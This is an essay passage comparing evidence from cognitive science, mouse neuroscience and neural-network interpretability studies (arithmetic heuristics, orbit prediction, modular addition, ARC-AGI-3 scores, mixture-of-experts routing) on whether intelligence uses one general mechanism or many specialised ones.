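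People can do topology partly because nobody has to invent it alone. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and others gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tests about space, quantities and causes, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right. On tests of learning from others and understanding what they want, the children got about 74 per cent and the apes about 35 per cent. *Trust and Cooperation* links this difference to how unusually cooperative people are.

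Creatures that copy one another well can build up methods that no individual could have worked out alone. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter cassava, which can release cyanide. Women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the liquid from the solids, boil the liquid and leave the solids for two more days. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste, so someone experimenting would probably stop there, and might become ill only years later. The full procedure is highly specialised and effective, but the people who follow it needn't know why it works.

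Long division, musical notation and the scientific experiment also spread from person to person. A capable adult therefore uses many specialised methods, as Minsky thought, but may have learned most of them from other people rather than inheriting them through evolution or discovering them alone. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a model in which division of labour lets a population maintain more skills but makes it more vulnerable when its numbers fall. For example, a village with only one potter can lose the skill of pottery when that potter dies.

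Culture weakens an argument for one mechanism and an argument for many, because we can't tell what is innate from the range or number of an adult's skills.

### Recordings from the whole brain

Until recently, neuroscientists mostly recorded from a few areas they already suspected of doing a particular job, which may have made the brain look more neatly divided than it is. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings that twelve laboratories made of about 620,000 neurons across 279 brain areas in 139 mice. A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre in return for water. When no pattern was visible, the mice still did better than chance by favouring the side where it had recently appeared more often.

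Information about the pattern's position was fairly concentrated. It appeared first in the visual areas, within about 80 milliseconds, and later in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain. Only 0.5 per cent of neurons distinguished left from right once the analysis allowed for other factors, such as the mouse's choice. By contrast, signals related to movement and reward appeared almost everywhere. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* (Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues, 2024) found that after mice had learned a different visual task, small groups of neurons in most brain areas added up evidence for a decision.

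These findings are evidence against the idea that one area makes the decision and the others only carry it out. They don't show that every area does the same work, since the same signal can reach areas with different functions. A neuron might also respond to a coming movement without helping to cause it. Meshulam and colleagues point out that in earlier studies, silencing an area with decision signals sometimes had little effect on the animal's behaviour.

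### One model for 160 experiments

Psychologists usually write a separate mathematical model for each kind of behaviour, such as gambling or remembering. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) replaced these with a single model called Centaur. They built it by further training Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, on written records of 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices.

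They tested Centaur on people whose choices it had not seen. On average it assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with about 57 per cent for the specialised models and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the published log losses.) It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did well on a gambling game with three options, although the training data had no games with exactly three. There it averaged about 66 per cent, and the specialised model about 38 per cent.

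Critics have questioned whether Centaur works like a mind. Jeffrey Bowers and others reported in 2025 that it could repeat 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people manage about seven. Sabrina Namazova and others found that Centaur predicts a person's next choice well when it can see the earlier ones, but behaves differently from people when it plays by itself. Binz and colleagues had run three simulations in which Centaur played by itself and found that it closely matched people's behaviour, so the result may depend on the experiment.

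Even if Centaur predicted human choices perfectly, that would not settle how many mechanisms people have. One set of equations can predict the paths of a bird and a thrown stone, even though only the bird has muscles. The success of one model shows that patterns in human choices have enough in common for a general learner to pick them up together. To show that people make those choices with one mechanism, someone would have to find a shared procedure inside the model and then find the same procedure in people.

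### Experiments that would separate the views

Testing patients like R.M. could help settle the dispute about cheating. If he lacks a mechanism for detecting cheaters, he should fail problems about cheating but solve the one about the prince and the jobs, which involves no exchange. If he has trouble working out what a speaker means, he should fail both. In a second experiment, people could practise for weeks with a new kind of rule unrelated to favours or danger. If they became as quick and accurate with it as they are with cheating, and remained so while doing a second task, experience could explain much of the original advantage.

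Training children intensively in one ability could also distinguish the explanations of g. If tests share many independent mechanisms, the children's scores on other tests should rise immediately, and most on the tests that share the most mechanisms with the practised ability. If abilities help one another to grow, those scores should rise slowly, over months or years. In a 2010 study by Adrian Owen and others, more than 11,000 adults practised computer exercises for six weeks and improved at those exercises, but not at other tests, even closely related ones. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to train a general mechanism directly, but such a mechanism might exist and be hard to improve, and six weeks may be too short for abilities to help one another.

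The chick experiment is a good model for testing built-in knowledge, because it gives the animal evidence against the supposed assumption and measures whether the animal gives it up. Researchers could raise chicks in worlds where similar things behave differently, or where moving objects never have goals. A general learner with helpful starting beliefs should slowly adapt to the new world, whereas a fixed mechanism should keep making the same mistakes.

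The most informative next experiment in mice would be to silence one brain area at a time while the same animals perform a wide range of tasks. If intelligence is mostly a collection of specialised methods, silencing an area should usually impair performance on only a few tasks. If it depends mostly on one mechanism, silencing the areas involved in that mechanism should impair performance on nearly all of the tasks, including those the mice have only just begun to learn.

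## Whether trained networks learn general methods or many shortcuts

Silencing a mouse's brain one area at a time is slow and difficult, but researchers can do the equivalent to a neural network in seconds. They can record every unit's activity, switch off any group of units and rerun the same problem. As with the mice, worse performance on a wide range of problems would point to one general method, and worse performance on only some would point to many shortcuts.

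### Arithmetic by vote

A language model splits text into tokens (words, parts of words or numbers) and processes them in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information between token positions, and thousands of neurons, which activate in response to particular patterns. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the components that do arithmetic in four models. They concentrated on a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, the numbers that training sets.

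The researchers gave the model a problem such as 226 − 68, then replaced the output of one component with what it had produced for a different problem, such as 21 + 17. If this changed the answer's probability a lot, the component was important. The components they found this way accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance. In each of the later layers, which produce the answer, about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent of the layer) were enough.

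Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a simple pattern. One neuron becomes active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one input, such as the first number being even.

A simplified example shows how such neurons can produce an exact answer. Suppose three of them respond to 226 − 68. The first adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, the second to every number from 140 to 165, and the third to every number ending in 8. Only 158, the correct answer, gets three points, even though no single neuron has done the subtraction.

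When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems with that pattern fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 per cent, and it usually fell less on other problems. Several patterns contribute to each answer, so accuracy didn't fall to zero. In another model, switching off the 25 neurons in each of these layers that were most relevant to a problem made nearly all the answers wrong. This was true even early in training, so the shortcuts don't seem to have replaced an earlier, more general method.

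The model isn't simply memorising answers either. There are far more additions with a total of at most 1,000 (about half a million) than there are important neurons. Nikankin and colleagues place the mechanism between memorisation and a true algorithm, and call it a "bag of heuristics".

How the model receives numbers may explain part of this. Llama 3 treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input doesn't contain the separate digits that children add in columns. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model given one digit at a time might work differently. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a small transformer to add numbers of a fixed length and found that it handled the digits in parallel, with different procedures for different positions. This is closer to the school method, although the model did badly on one rare kind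 of sum.

### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), they replaced parts of a model with components that were easier to interpret and that they had trained to imitate the originals. They then traced how these components' features, meaning the patterns they respond to, influenced one another. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once:

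1. A rough path combines "near 36" with "near 60" and concludes that the total is near 92.
2. An exact path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and concludes that the total ends in 5.
3. Later features combine the two results to give 95.

Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so this works whenever the rough total is off by less than 5. Here it is off by 3, but a rough total of 89 would lead to 85, the wrong answer. If the rough total is always within that margin, the two shortcuts together always give the right answer. This makes it harder to distinguish an algorithm from a bag of heuristics, because an approximate part can be harmless if another part corrects it.

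When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. A model's account of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence of what happens inside it.

The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is specialised, but the model doesn't use it only for written sums. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It also helped predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because counting 36 years from 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

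Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, reports something similar in Llama 3.1. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It seems to use the same addition mechanism for several tasks of this type. A part of a network can therefore be specialised for one computation and still be used in different tasks.

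### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained why. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means no error).

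Vafa and colleagues then gave the network some examples of the force on a planet and trained it to predict the rest. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. A separate program searched for the formula that best described the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times when they applied it to a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities, so the test could find the law.

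They found a similar gap with the board game Othello. A transformer trained on lists of moves almost always predicted a legal next move. But when they trained such networks further to describe the board, the networks often got pieces wrong, yet the boards they described had the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had apparently kept what they needed to predict moves and lost some of the other information about the board.

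Vafa and colleagues also found that learning to predict moves helped the Othello transformer identify which colour had more pieces on the board. After further training on this question, it was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for a network that had the same further training but had not first learned to predict moves. The evidence therefore points to incomplete knowledge of the board rather than none.

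In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) think the orbit network failed partly because of how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. At first the network had no information that token 3,000 was next to token 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary coordinates and added small random errors during training so that the network would learn to handle its own errors.

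They also varied how many past positions the network could see. The table shows how accurately they could read two quantities from its internal activity with a simple formula, again measured by R².

| Positions the network can see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A short calculation shows why two positions favour Newton. Over a short time step,

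next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet in a circular orbit is at 1.000 along some line from the sun and was at 0.980 one step ago. Moving in a straight line would take it to 1.020, but gravity changes this by −0.040 in the units Liu and colleagues used, which brings it to 0.980, correct to three decimal places. A network given only two positions has to compute that correction, but one given 100 can fit an ellipse and continue along it, which Liu and colleagues found gave better predictions.

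The ellipse is a general rule, because it covers every orbit in the data. But it would not help with a falling apple, which Newton's law also covers. So a network can learn a compact method that works throughout its training task but is too narrow to use on another.

The result doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues, who tested whether a network would apply Newton's law to a new task. Liu and colleagues tested whether they could read the force from the network's activity, and they could do so only because they already knew what to look for. They also had to choose the two-step limit themselves, so they supplied some of the physics.

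### One exact method

The clearest example of a network that learned a single algorithm is from 2023. Neel Nanda and others trained a small transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 0 follows 112 and so 100 + 20 = 7. They showed it 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network first memorised those answers and got almost all the other sums wrong, but after much more training it got nearly all of them right.

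They looked inside the network and found that it was treating numbers as angles. A 12-hour clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is 240 degrees and 7 is 210. Together they make 450 degrees, which is the same direction as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

The network scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the total. The correct answer scores 1, but its neighbours score almost as much, at 0.87. Adding a second hand that moves 150 degrees an hour solves this, because the neighbours score −0.87 on it. The two scores together give the correct answer 2 and no wrong answer more than 1. The network that Nanda and others studied most closely used five such hands.

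This method works for every pair of numbers, including pairs the network was not trained on, but it only does addition on a clock with 113 hours. Like the rule for Nim, it is completely specialised but is not a heuristic. Nikankin and colleagues point out that such findings come from small networks trained for one purpose and may not apply to large language models.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

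Language models can also pick up a new task from examples in their input, without any change to their weights. Given 3 → 7, 5 → 11 and 10 → 21, where the rule is to double the number and add one, a model can continue with 8 → 17.

In 2022 Shivam Garg and others trained a transformer on prompts of this kind, each with its own randomly chosen linear rule. On new rules, it was nearly as accurate as least squares, the standard statistical method for the problem. In 2023 Allan Raventós and others found that this depended on the variety of the training data. A network trained on only a few rules treated every new example as if it came from one of them, while a network trained on more than a certain number could handle new rules. The same training procedure can therefore produce either a list of known cases or a general method for that type of problem.

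Catherine Olsson and others at Anthropic described one mechanism behind this ability in 2022. Some attention heads find an earlier appearance of the current token and predict the token that followed it. If a text contains "Dursley" after "Mr", these heads raise the probability of "Dursley" the next time "Mr" appears. This simple mechanism works on almost any content, including random strings of tokens.

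### What the scores of late 2026 add

The systems that companies now sell are far larger than most of these networks and can do a much wider range of things. Genewein and colleagues list achievements that include finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, drafting patches for them, and proposing new uses for existing drugs. But several different systems did these things, so the list is better evidence of what current methods can achieve than of how broad any one network's abilities are.

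GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a better test because the same model has scores on very different exams. The technology site QbitAI reported that it scored 97.6 per cent, which OpenAI rounds to 98, on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. FrontierMath is a collection of research-level mathematics problems that its publisher, Epoch AI, had corrected in June.

The other exam, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives results for two harnesses, which are the programs that connect a model to the games. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier turns, and the software condenses conversations that get too long.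 The table shows the scores at each setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the higher score to the harness. This fairly explains the difference between the scores, because the same trained network took both tests. But the adapter contains no rules or solutions for the games, so the ability to work out the rules must come from the model. The adapter is like letting a player remember earlier turns, whereas the Standard harness allows only a notepad. Using the ability reliably over a long game depends on what the model can remember.

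Results from an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, support this reading. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of the same two features on that model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent with the Standard harness, and tripling that gives about 23 per cent. If the tripling applies to the same games, better memory alone can't explain Astra's 99.9 per cent.

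The gap doesn't show how much each of the two features contributed, and neither score shows whether Astra uses one mechanism or thousands. Astra's notes show that it builds a compact description of each new game, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". That is a general strategy, but the network could carry it out with many specialised parts. The games are also predictable and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

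### One training method, many mechanisms

Nearly all of these networks learned the same way. The training program compares the network's prediction with the correct one and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this millions of times. The procedure favours a single algorithm over many shortcuts, or the reverse, only when one reduces the error sooner or is easier to reach by small steps.

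This training procedure is about as general as a method can be, and it produced both the thousands of arithmetic neurons in Llama 3 and the single algorithm for the 113-hour clock. The success of general training, the subject of Sutton's bitter lesson and of the work on networks trained on random programs, is therefore not evidence that the resulting network uses a general mechanism. Nor is finding shortcuts inside a network evidence that engineers should go back to writing specialised methods by hand.

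Training can produce a network that itself learns from its prompt. How general this learning is has to be tested separately from the training procedure. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of this on three leading models of 2025. They gave each model the path of a planet and 10 of 450 force values, and asked it to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, and current models might do better.

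### Are the experts specialists?

Goldfeder and colleagues cite mixture-of-experts models as evidence of internal specialisation. Designers divide these models into parts called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 256 such experts in each of 58 layers, or 14,848 in all, and picks 8 per layer for each token. Each of those layers also has one expert that handles every token.

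In 2024, the French company Mistral examined its Mixtral model, which has eight experts per layer, and found no clear division by subject, despite what the name "expert" suggests. Papers on biology and philosophy went to much the same experts. The patterns it did find were more like grammar. For example, the spaces that indent code tended to go to the same experts.

Other models divide their work differently. Also in 2024, Niklas Muennighoff and others reported that in OLMoE, a model with 64 experts per layer, some experts handled far more than their share of scientific papers or computer code. Designers usually train the router to spread work about equally among the experts so that no hardware sits idle. This discourages divisions by subject that would give some experts much more text than others.

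In a mixture-of-experts model, even an expert that mostly handles chemistry could not answer a chemistry question by itself, as a chemist could. It transforms one token at a time in one layer, and the model adds its output to those of the other chosen experts before passing the result on. DeepSeek-V3 limits which experts can work on the same token, but the router in a single layer can still choose among about 7 × 10^13 different sets of eight, so a skill may depend on a combination of experts rather than any single one.

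Engineers use the design mainly because it saves computation. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them, or 5.5 per cent, for each token.
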